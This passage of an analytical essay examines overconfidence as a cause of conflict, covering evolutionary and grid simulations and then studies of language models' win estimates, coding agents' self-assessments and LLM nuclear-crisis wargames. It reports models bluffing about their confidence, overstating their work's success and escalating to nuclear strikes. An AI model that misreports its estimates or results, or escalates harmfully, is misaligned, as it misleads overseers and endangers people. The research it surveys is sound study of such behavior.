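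Each individual claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger than its rival. If both judged strength perfectly, only the stronger one would claim it, and they would never fight. But each sees its rival's strength with some error. In the simplest version, the error always has the same size, e, and is equally likely to make the rival look stronger or weaker. Individuals can also be biased about their own strength. Over many generations, those that gain more leave more descendants, or others copy them.

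Overconfidence can benefit an individual in two ways. A weak individual sometimes gets a contested resource because a stronger rival mistakenly backs down, and a strong individual is less likely to back down from a contest it would have won.

#### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose everyone in the population overrates their own strength by exactly e, and consider two individuals whose strengths differ by less than 2e. The stronger one always makes a claim, because its overconfidence offsets any error about its rival. The weaker one makes a claim half the time, when its error makes the rival look weak. So the stronger one always gets r and pays c half the time, while the weaker one gets nothing and pays c half the time. An individual is equally likely to be in either position, so on average it gains

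(r − c)/2.

Now a cautious newcomer arrives who underrates its own strength by e. It never makes a claim when it is weaker, and does so only half the time when it is stronger. Half of those claims lead to a fight. Its average gain is

r/4 − c/8.

Overconfident individuals do better when r is more than 1.5 times c. Johnson and Fowler show that above this ratio, an overconfident population also resists invasion by every other type, including individuals who judge themselves accurately.

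Something that benefits an individual may still harm the group. Suppose the resource is worth 16 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10. Here are the average gains in the same closely matched contests.

| | Against cautious rivals | Against overconfident rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious individual | 4 | 2.75 |
| Overconfident individual | 8.75 | 3 |

Overconfident individuals gain more than cautious ones whatever their rivals are like, so overconfidence spreads. Yet once everyone is overconfident, each gains 3 on average, less than the 4 each would gain if everyone were cautious. This happens whenever the resource is worth between 1.5 and 2 times the cost of a fight.

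When the resource is worth between a third and 1.5 times the cost of a fight, the population can settle into a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals. Accurate self-assessment can also survive in this range if errors about rivals are small enough. Below a third, underconfidence can take over. Johnson and Fowler also tried a more realistic version in which errors follow a bell curve. There, the overconfident took over when the resource was worth more than about 0.7 times the cost of a fight, and the underconfident took over when it was worth less. Accurate self-assessment survived only at exactly that threshold. The harder it was to judge rivals, the larger the winning bias became.

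#### What the model leaves out

In the earlier bargaining examples, the prize was worth ten times what each side lost by fighting, well above either threshold. But the individuals in this model cannot bargain. They claim the whole resource or nothing, so they avoid the main danger of overconfidence in the bargaining model, which is losing a good settlement by demanding too much.

The model also provides no evidence that overconfidence causes fights. Johnson and Fowler built in the rule that individuals make a claim when they think they are stronger, so those who overrate themselves make more claims. They acknowledge that a link between overconfidence and conflict is "close to our original assumption". They show when such a bias could spread, which may help explain why people have it.

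### Fifty states on a grid

In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson and colleagues asked the same question about states. Their simulated world is a grid of 900 provinces divided among 50 states, each with a capital. When a state compares itself with a neighbor, it multiplies its own resources by its confidence factor, so a state with a factor of 2 counts its 100 units of resources as 200. States see each other's resources accurately, so a state can't intimidate its neighbors by being overconfident. Confidence factors vary widely at the start, but the median is 1, so the typical state judges its own strength correctly.

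The simulation then repeats five steps:

1. Each state collects one unit of resources from each of its provinces.
2. It estimates its chance of defeating each neighbor and attacks the one it has the best chance against, as long as it puts that chance above a threshold, normally 0.5.
3. It divides its resources among all the wars it is fighting, including those its neighbors started.
4. The states fight. The side that has committed more resources is more likely to win, and only true resources count.
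5. The winner takes one neighboring province from the loser. If a state loses its capital, its remaining provinces become independent, and so do any provinces that a war cuts off from their capital. These new states keep the old state's confidence factor.

A state with 100 units and a confidence factor of 2 will attack a neighbor with 150, while an accurate state of the same size will not. So the extra wars that overconfident states fight are all against stronger opponents. Overconfident states still usually took over the simulated population, although Johnson and colleagues had expected these wars to wipe them out. In one typical run, the winning type overestimated its resources about fourfold.

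The team varied the size and shape of the grid, the number of states, how decisive an advantage in resources was, and how much the states' confidence varied at the start. They ran each of the 162 combinations 50 times. The median confidence factor at the end was above 1 in every combination and averaged about 1.6. But extremely overconfident states did badly, as did extremely underconfident ones.

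#### Why the bold states won

Johnson and colleagues give three reasons. They call the first the lottery effect. Overconfident states fight more wars, and although many are eliminated, a few win several in a row. Each victory brings more resources, which makes the next one easier. Cautious states fight mostly when a stronger neighbor attacks them, and they slowly lose their land.

This result depends heavily on how one measures success. Most runs ended with a single state owning everything, so the result is about which kind of state wins, not how the average overconfident state fares. Van Veelen and Nowak (2011) make a similar point about roulette in a commentary on Johnson and Fowler's model. People who believe they are good at roulette lose money on average, but the biggest winners will be people who played a lot.

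The second reason is that several states often attack the same weak neighbor, which then has to divide its forces. States in the simulation do not foresee this, so a state that judges its own strength accurately can underestimate its chance of winning. Some overconfidence may simply correct that error.

Evidence from real wars gives this mechanism little support. In Lindley and Schildkraut's data, initiators won 62 percent of the eight wars in which other countries joined only their side, not much more than the 55 percent they won across all wars. Countries that joined the target seemed to make a much bigger difference, but the simulation has no defensive alliances. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that such alliances could protect weak states, but argue that they are hard to organize because each member would rather the others did the fighting.

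The third reason is the threshold for attacking. If states attack only when they think they have at least an 80 percent chance of winning, an accurate state passes up many wars it would probably win, and an overconfident one fights them. A threshold above 50 percent therefore favors overconfidence even more. With a threshold below 50 percent, even accurate states attack stronger neighbors, and overconfident states attack more of them, so underconfident states do best.

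#### When war becomes expensive

In all 162 combinations, fighting used up no resources, although the loser gave up a province. Johnson and colleagues then made each side lose resources equal to a fixed share of what its opponent had committed. At a share of 10 percent, a state loses 20 units fighting a neighbor that commits 200, and 5 fighting one that commits 50. This rule hurts overconfident states most because they pick the strongest opponents. They still took over when the share was low, but the survivors' median confidence fell as the share rose.

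Johnson and colleagues think modern wars have probably become too damaging for overconfidence to still benefit states, and that people may have kept a bias that was once useful. They add that leaders often suffer little of the harm from war themselves, so it may do little to deter them.

As in Johnson and Fowler's model, the states follow a rule to attack when their estimated chance of winning is high enough. Because this rule is built into the simulation, the results cannot confirm that confidence makes real governments attack. They show only which states survive, and even that depends on a world in which no state can negotiate and every state looks for a target at every step.

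### Overconfident, or willing to take a chance?

Johnson and colleagues distinguish overconfidence from aggression, which they define as a willingness to attack whatever the odds. In Johnson and Fowler's model, individuals who always make a claim also fight rivals who are obviously much stronger, so they do worse than moderately overconfident individuals.

Overconfidence is harder to separate from a willingness to take risks. Van Veelen and Nowak point out that the winning behavior in Johnson and Fowler's model could come from overconfidence combined with a simple rule, or from accurate beliefs combined with a willingness to fight rivals who seem slightly stronger. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) similarly distinguish biased beliefs from biased outcomes, and argue that a biased belief can still lead to the best available decision.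 Selection acts on behavior, so a successful strategy need not involve a false belief.

The same is true of the simulated states. With the threshold at 0.5, a state with a confidence factor of 1.5 attacks its weakest neighbor if that neighbor is less than 1.5 times as strong as itself. A state that knew its exact strength but was willing to attack anyone up to 1.5 times as strong would fight the same wars and conquer the same provinces. Johnson and colleagues prefer overconfidence as an explanation because it is simple and requires less information, not because the simulation's results favor it. Only the overconfident state would call off an attack on a stronger neighbor if it learned how strong it really was.

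## How well language models judge their own chances

An experimenter can ask a language model to estimate its chance of winning as often as necessary and hide the answer from its opponent, whereas historians must infer a leader's confidence from letters and speeches. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) did this with models that debated each other in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. Their results are the closest yet to a direct measurement of mutual optimism in language models.

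### Both sides expect to win the debate

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates on six policy motions among ten models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each side wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the models privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100 and explained their reasoning.

The models' average estimate of their own chance of winning was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the final ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were above 75%.

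Prasad and Nguyen tried using AI judges to decide who won these debates, but the winners remain uncertain because the judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The evidence of overconfidence does not depend on the verdicts. Exactly one side wins each debate, so the debaters' true chances of winning average 50%, and well-calibrated estimates would too. This holds after every round, because an argument that raises one side's chances lowers the other's by the same amount. It also holds if one side of the motion is easier to defend. The AI judges gave about 70% of the debates to the side opposing the motion, but a model that knew this would have said 70% when opposing and 30% when proposing, which still averages 50%.

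A more serious concern is that the numbers may not have been probabilities. The models were told to think of them as bets in dollars, and someone with a 60% chance of winning an even bet might reasonably stake everything. But when Prasad and Nguyen told models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average opening number was 50, so most models probably treated the number as a probability.

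That was one of three further sets of debates, in which each model faced a copy of itself. The table also shows what the averages would mean if each pair could either divide a prize or fight over it. A deal exists only if the two sides' joint cost of fighting is larger than the amount by which the sum of their estimates exceeds 100%.

| Debate | Average opening estimate | Average closing estimate | Both sides end above 75% | Joint cost needed for a deal, at opening | Joint cost needed for a deal, at close |
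|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% | 46% of the prize | 67% |
| Copies, told that the opponent is equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% | 28% | 50% |
| Copies that also see each other's estimates | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 27% | 48% |
| Copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

If two sides each put their chance of winning at 72.9%, their estimates add up to 145.8%, so they can settle only if their combined losses from fighting would exceed 45.8% of the prize. If each puts its chance at 57.1%, the threshold is 14.2%. In most of the earlier bargaining examples, these losses were a tenth of the prize for each side, or 20% in total, so only the models that knew their odds could have made a deal.

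These costs are only an illustration, since losing a debate, unlike losing a war, destroys nothing. The models also had no opportunity to settle, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have turned down a fair offer. Each model had just written a speech in favor of its own side, which may have raised its estimate of its chances in a way that counting soldiers would not.

### Telling models the odds

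Showing the copies each other's estimates made almost no difference. Robert Aumann's theorem implies that two rational debaters with a common prior would have reached estimates that add up to 100%. Either the models were not reasoning this way, or the estimates they showed each other were partly bluff.

There is some evidence that the models bluffed. Just under half of their private notes contained a numerical estimate of their chances. In debates between different models, 9.4% of these estimates differed from the one the model then submitted. The share rose to 20.4% when opponents could see the submitted estimates, and in most of these cases the submitted estimate was higher than the private one. A model's announced confidence, like a government's, may therefore be a poor guide to its real estimate. However, closing estimates were about as high when opponents could not see them, so bluffing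 cannot explain most of the overconfidence.

Telling models that their chance of winning was exactly 50% worked much better. Their opening estimates averaged 50%, but this was partly a coincidence, because low and high estimates offset each other. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36% and GPT-4o mini 57%, and only o3-mini gave 50% every time. The effect also wore off a little during the debate, with the overall average rising to 55.8% by the second speech. An experimenter who tells models their odds in a wargame should therefore check that each model's own estimate matches those odds, both at the start and when it decides whether to attack.

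Asking the models to consider why their opponent could win also helped, mostly by limiting how much their confidence grew. With this prompt, the average estimate rose by 3 percentage points over the debate, from 67% to 70%, instead of by 10 or 11. This resembles the effect of listing weaknesses in the mock lawsuits. But the models still began the debate overconfident.

People are overconfident about debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study by Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. The debaters' estimates varied far more than the models', with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with about 8. Prasad and Nguyen take this to mean that people adjust more to the situation, which is plausible, but the estimates could also vary because some people are boastful and others modest.

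### Agents that expect their work to succeed

The debate models date from early 2025 or before, but newer models are also overconfident, at least about their own programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult software tasks to agents, which are models that use tools such as a file editor to carry out long tasks. Separate agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work started, at three points during it, and after it ended.

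| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Gemini's agents succeeded 22% of the time, but the agents that reviewed their finished work predicted a 77% success rate. Before the work began, the average prediction for Gemini was 99%.

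Confidence fell during the work, and Claude's even dropped below its actual success rate. It fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, so the drop does not suggest that the agents noticed when they were in trouble. Confidence then jumped when reviewers saw a finished solution. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer whether or not it works.

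Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite pattern in an earlier set of Claude models, which became more overconfident as they worked through programming tasks. In that experiment, the working agent rated its own progress, while in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment another agent assessed the work. That might explain the difference, but the models and tasks were different too. Both teams found that every model they tested was overconfident overall.

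Asking reviewers to look for bugs first made them less confident. They gave 72% of failed attempts at least a 0.7 chance of success without this instruction, and 45% with it. The instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount for good and bad work, so it became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. Estimates from Claude and Gemini fell more for bad work than for good, which suggests that these two models found real problems, though the differences were not statistically significant.

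These results measure overestimation, but a win estimate depends on overplacement. An agent that gives itself a 77% chance of finishing a task might give a rival agent 85%, and so expect to lose a competition between them. Moore and Healy found that people on hard tasks tend to overestimate their own performance while rating themselves below others. Kaddour and colleagues found large overestimation on hard tasks, but this does not show that two coding agents would each expect to beat the other.

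Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tried to measure overplacement more directly by asking models to answer questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and to state their confidence in each role. But this measures how a model imitates other people's confidence rather than how it would compare itself with a particular opponent, so the debates remain the better evidence.

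### Good forecasts of other people's affairs

Language models are much better at predicting events that do not involve them. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. By the summer of 2026, Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, their lead was 0.26 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.935). People still took the top four places in the individual ranking, ahead of every bot. On another test, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts leading models about level with the most accurate human forecasters.

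These results come from different systems, so they don't show that the same system forecasts elections well and its own success badly. The forecasting bots are specialized systems, and Metaculus compared only the best ten of 274 with the professionals. The debaters were older, ordinary models. But age cannot be the whole explanation. Kaddour and colleagues tested three of the strongest models of the time and found that, after finishing a task, the models overestimated their success by 34 to 55 percentage points. A few months later, in spring 2026, the gap between bots and professionals was already small.

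One possible reason is that a new model has little evidence about its own abilities to learn from, whereas there are long records of how often governments fall or prices rise. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* quotes the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer, one of the university's researchers, who doubts that chatbots use introspection to judge their confidence, or at least that they do so "skillfully".

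Another possible reason is that models favor their own output. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rated how likely each of the four possible answers to a multiple-choice question was to be correct. Since only one answer can be right, the four ratings should add up to 100%. Depending on how the experimenters measured confidence, the average total was between 135% and 243% when they presented the answers as a user's, and between 198% and 315% when they presented them as the model's own.

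Part of this overconfidence resembles that of the national security officials in Jeffrey Friedman's survey, who tended to overrate whichever of two opposite statements they saw. The models' extra confidence in their own answers is more like favoring one's own side, but it does not always occur. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions higher than its own.

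These results suggest that a model's role in a conflict could affect how well it judges the odds. If an official asks a model whether country A would defeat country B, the model is making something like an ordinary forecast. A model playing A's leader is judging its own chances, and might give A a higher chance of winning on the same facts. An experimenter could test this by giving both roles to copies of one model and comparing their estimates.

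### Whether the number guides the decision

An inflated win estimate can cause a fight only if it affects the decision to attack. A model might output a 75% chance of winning because people often make such claims, and then choose its action for other reasons.

Barkan and colleagues tested the connection by offering models nine programming contracts in a row, each of which the model could accept or decline. An accepted contract paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for code that failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would so earn nothing on average, while one that perfectly predicted which tasks it could do would make 50 cents per contract offered.

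All the models were too optimistic, but their decisions closely followed their stated estimates. They accepted contracts when their estimate was above a certain level and declined otherwise, so their losses came mainly from bad estimates. If models also followed their estimates in a wargame, correcting a model's win estimate would change whether it attacked.

This evidence has a weakness, because the models had to write their estimate and then their decision in the same reply. A model that has just written "90%" is likely to write "yes" next simply because that makes a consistent answer, and it might have decided differently if nobody had asked for a number.

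The contracts also showed that a model's behavior can change much more than its confidence. After several failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of the contracts, which was the right proportion, but its average estimate of success fell much less and stayed too high. The researchers attributed this to risk aversion, which would make a small loss of confidence have a large effect on how many contracts it accepted. A model that attacks less after a defeat in a wargame may therefore not have become much more realistic about its chances.

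#### When actions contradict estimates

Other researchers asked for estimates and decisions separately and found a weaker connection between them. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found that models' bets on a prediction market often contradicted the probabilities they had given elsewhere. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models could decline to answer questions. Their stated confidence helped predict whether they were right, but they kept answering even when mistakes carried heavy penalties, and did worse than they would have by acting on that confidence.

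Stronger models' stated probabilities seem to be more consistent with their decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model had, the decision would not help predict who was ill once the probability was known. It did help, so the decisions drew on information that the estimates left out, but the effect was small for the strongest models.

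Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a broader test that included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. They asked the models 16 questions about each of 500 patients who might have kidney disease, 500 situations from the hidden-role game Werewolf, and 500 pairs of conditions from social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to vote to eliminate a player who might be the werewolf. They then used some of a model's answers about each case to estimate a single number, which they tried to use as a summary of the model's view, and predicted the remaining answers from it.

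This method worked well for the most capable models. The number ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, a single direct question about the probability provided more than 90% of this predictive power. Stated probabilities were less predictive in weaker models.

The same experiment may help to explain why bets and estimates sometimes disagree. Smolin and Wilder gave some models the same choice in three forms:

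- Act if the probability is above 33%.
- Act on the basis that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm.
- Accept a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not.

Someone who only cares about the average result should act at the same probability in all three. Weaker models often accepted the bet only at a higher probability, while the strongest models acted at nearly the same probability in all three. So when a model outputs 40% and refuses the bet, its estimate may be about 40% and the refusal may come from an aversion to betting. Wargames could produce the opposite error if the word "attack" leads a model to act when its estimate doesn't justify it.

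These results do not show that the strongest models' estimates are accurate, since a model can act consistently on a mistaken belief. The test also covered only single decisions, with no opponent to respond. A model's estimate for the same situation can also vary between runs. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their probabilities came from differences in the reasoning they had written first. An estimate from one run may therefore be a poor guide to the decision in another, but asking for both in the same run could influence the decision.

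#### Changing a model's confidence from inside

Experimenters can directly alter the calculations that produce a language model's answer, whereas they can change a person's confidence only indirectly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first measured GPT-4o's confidence in its answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They then asked the same questions again, this time allowing the model to decline to answer. Each additional 10 percentage points of confidence in the first round made the model about 12 points less likely to decline.

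They then intervened in another model, Gemma 3, by adding a pattern of internal activity typical of confident answers, or the reverse of that pattern. The model declined 66.5% of the questions under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7% under the strongest push toward high confidence. The push toward high confidence gave the model no new information, and the answers it gave were slightly less accurate.

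This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the researchers may have changed more than confidence. They found the pattern by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over declining with questions where it only slightly did, so the pattern could partly represent eagerness to answer rather than an expectation of being right. A wargame experiment using this method would have the same problem separating confidence in victory from eagerness to attack.

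### Confidence at the moment of attack

Like Alice in the dice game, a model can be well calibrated on average and still badly misjudge its chances in the situations where it attacks.

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested a language model's estimates during play in a variant of chess. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, but either player can secretly transfer royal status to another piece during the game. On each turn, the model chose a move and estimated which enemy piece was royal. Its opponent was a simple program that always followed the same rules.

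Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures in which it gave the target a more than 50% chance of being the royal piece, and it was right once. These captures accounted for almost all of the excess error that Joshi measured in the model's estimates at captures. Part of the reason may be that players can capture only pieces within reach, and a hidden royal piece is less likely to be one of them. A model that does not allow for this will overestimate the chance that a piece it can capture is royal.

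The result may not apply to other models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst calibrated of 15 models in a separate test that Joshi cites, and the other models Joshi examined made only 8 to 24 confident captures per configuration. Gemini's estimates also may not have caused its captures, since taking a piece is often a good chess move whether or not the piece is royal. Gemini could win games despite these errors, so its game results alone would not have revealed them.

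In poker, as in a crisis, an opponent's willingness to raise the stakes is evidence of strength. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain took 1,084 estimates that an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, made of its opponent's cards and compared them with two calculations. One used only the cards the model could see, and the other also used the opponent's bets. The model's estimates were closer to the calculation that ignored the betting, though the difference was small and newer models may do better. Players in the dice game bet too often because they make the same mistake of ignoring what an opponent's bets imply.

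## Language-model agents in simulated crises

A language model that overrates its chances of winning debates might also overrate its chances of winning a war when it plays the leader of a country. To find out whether this makes it attack, a researcher needs to know both how likely the model thinks it is to win and what it then does. In the best-known crisis simulations, researchers recorded what models did, and some also asked about beliefs other than the chance of winning, such as what the rival would do next.

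In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, point out that GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, escalated most. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. These findings are about the models' actions and don't show whether the models expected to win.

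### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) came closer to measuring what models believe. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

Each turn, the models assessed the situation, then forecast their rival's next action, and finally announced an intention and privately chose an action that could differ from it. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. A full-scale conventional assault scored 80, hinting at nuclear use 125, a first tactical nuclear strike 450, and a threat to destroy major cities 850. The side that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory, and a large enough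 lead won the game outright.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's action minus the model's forecast, on average | +43 | −6 | −55 |
| Model's own average action, no deadline | 78 | 187 | 183 |
| Model's own average action, with a deadline | 200 | 198 | 180 |
| Wins and losses against other models, no deadline | 0–4 | 6–0 | 1–3 |
| Wins and losses against other models, with a deadline | 6–2 | 2–4 | 3–5 |

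GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint from its rivals than they showed. In games without a deadline it was by far the most passive of the three models, though it should have been the most aggressive if this kind of optimism led to attack. When it played itself, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use. Claude's forecasts were almost unbiased, and it escalated steadily. Gemini expected its rivals to go further than they did, yet it escalated about as much as Claude. Payne suggests that Gemini may have been reacting to threats it had exaggerated, which would make fear a better explanation for its escalation than optimism.

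GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, but its stated reasons don't suggest growing optimism. In one game, two sides competed for mineral deposits that would all go to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and launched a tactical nuclear strike, reasoning that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It won. If a leader in this position had no chance of winning through restraint and one chance in ten by striking, a leader who cared only about winning should strike, despite probably losing. Players who had fallen behind in the diamond game had a similar incentive.

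### A forecast is not a win estimate

Payne's results count against the simple idea that a leader who is optimistic about a crisis will attack. They do not settle whether mutual optimism leads models to fight, because Payne asked what the rival would do next, not who would win.

Expecting a rival to show restraint can make an attack seem less risky, since the rival may not hit back, but it can also make holding back seem safe. Suppose a leader wants only to match its rival, which is about to hint at nuclear use (125). If the leader forecasts a conventional assault (80), it will order one too and lose territory. With a better forecast, it would have escalated further. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been passive partly because it was optimistic about its rivals.

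A leader's forecast of its rival's moves has some bearing on its chance of winning this game, because territory went to whichever side escalated more. But a leader who expects restraint from its rival should expect to gain territory only if it plans to escalate more than the rival. To turn the forecasts in Payne's study into estimates of the chance of winning, we would need to know what each model planned to do for the rest of the game.

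The average bias is also hard to interpret because the scores at the top of the scale are far apart. A model that forecasts a conventional assault and then faces a threat to destroy its cities is wrong by 770 points. One such error every 18 turns would produce an average bias of 43 even if every other forecast were perfect. GPT-5.2 underestimated its rival by at least 200 points in 11% of its forecasts, compared with 6% for Claude and 8% for Gemini. Its bias may therefore come largely from occasional large underestimates rather than from constant optimism. The published average combines games with and without deadlines, so it cannot show whether GPT-5.2's forecasts changed when its behavior did.

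#### Few games, and leaders with a script

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The comparison between bias and aggression has only three data points, one for each model.

Games with deadlines also had different stories from games without them. Those without a deadline were about alliances or a shift in global power, while those with one were about scarce minerals, a feared nuclear strike, the survival of the regime or a military standoff. According to the instructions for the nuclear-strike story, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. A model that attacks after reading this may be pre-empting its rival, whatever its estimate of its chances in a longer war. Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the deadlines from the stories, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough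 across stories to make the deadlines the more likely cause.

Each leader also had an assigned personality. The president of one country was cautious and worried about his image. The premier of the other had a high tolerance for risk and made decisions intuitively, "with bravado". The president's intelligence briefing described the premier's appetite for risk as dangerously high. The models' confidence and aggression could therefore have come partly from the assigned personalities. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This is a good reason to think that the personalities do not explain the differences between models, but it does not show how the models would have behaved without them.

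#### Why nobody made a concession

No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The most accommodating action the models took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up only about 7% of their choices. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming.

The rules gave the models little reason to concede, which may explain behavior that looks like an appetite for conflict. The side that chose the milder action lost territory. Unless both sides launched an all-out nuclear attack at once, one side's loss was the other's gain, so there was no settlement that both leaders would prefer to continuing the conflict. Even a leader with accurate beliefs and no taste for fighting would have had little reason to make concessions.

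### Confidence before defeat

The most striking signs of overconfidence come from turns just before a model lost. In the eleventh turn of a twelve-turn standoff, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points of territory and needed 5 to win outright. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". Claude forecast a nuclear test, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities and won the game.

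Gemini underestimated how far GPT-5.2 would escalate in two games. In one, it dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as a bluff and forecast an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 ordered a series of tactical nuclear strikes. In the other, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still forecast only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning before a strategic strike.

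Both games then ended in strategic nuclear war, although GPT-5.2 had not chosen it. Payne had included a small chance that a nuclear-level action would accidentally go further than intended, and this happened in both games. Gemini's second forecast of GPT-5.2's decision was therefore less wrong than the outcome suggests.

These mistakes were about how far the rival would escalate, which Fearon treated separately from disagreement about strength. Payne also picked out the examples after the defeats, so they have the same weakness as stories about overconfident generals. Claude was just as dismissive in a game without a deadline, where it concluded that GPT-5.2 always backed down when the nuclear danger became real, and it won that game.

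### Have models learned to bluster?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, praise Payne's design but object to using games between models as evidence about human crises. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgment and that games between models can teach us only about models. This is a sound warning to military planners, but it matters less for explaining why models attack.

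Their explanation of the escalation is more relevant here. Models learn about nuclear strategy from published writing, which covers threats and resolve far more than backing down or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public and mostly express their doubts in private. A model trained on such texts might escalate because leaders in those texts do, even if it had not predicted victory. It might stop escalating if the same crisis were described in less familiar terms.

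Panda and Reddie call this plausible but unproven. By itself, it does not explain why GPT-5.2 was so restrained without a deadline. Payne suspects that training on human feedback taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation unless the alternative was certain defeat, but he cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training details.

### Attacking when there are no odds to misjudge

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game. In each round, two players independently choose to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. A player does best by attacking while the other does nothing. Peace is second best, mutual attack is third, and doing nothing while the other attacks is worst. The game stops after ten rounds, but in the baseline version the players don't know this.

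Chupilkin ran 320 games in four versions, with 20 games for each model in each version. One version had three players, another told the players that there would be exactly ten rounds, and another let them send public messages. This table shows the share of games that ended in war. Some of the figures for individual models were calculated from the published totals.

| | Baseline | Three players | Known end | Messages |
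|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Overestimating the chances of victory cannot explain these wars, because the players had no armies to compare and an attack could not fail. Chupilkin also did not tell the players their odds of winning or ask them to give any.

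A player's decision to attack depends on whether it expects the other to attack. Suppose a player scores 3 for attacking a peaceful opponent, 2 for each peaceful round, 1 if both attack, and 0 if only the opponent attacks. If there is only one round, attacking is better whatever the opponent does. A player that hopes for two peaceful rounds should attack at once only if it thinks the opponent is more likely than not to attack in the first. If it hopes for ten, it should attack at once only if it is about 95% sure that the opponent will. Fear can therefore cause a war in this game without any optimism, and so can greed, since attacking a peaceful opponent scores the most of the four outcomes.

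#### The models' stated reasons

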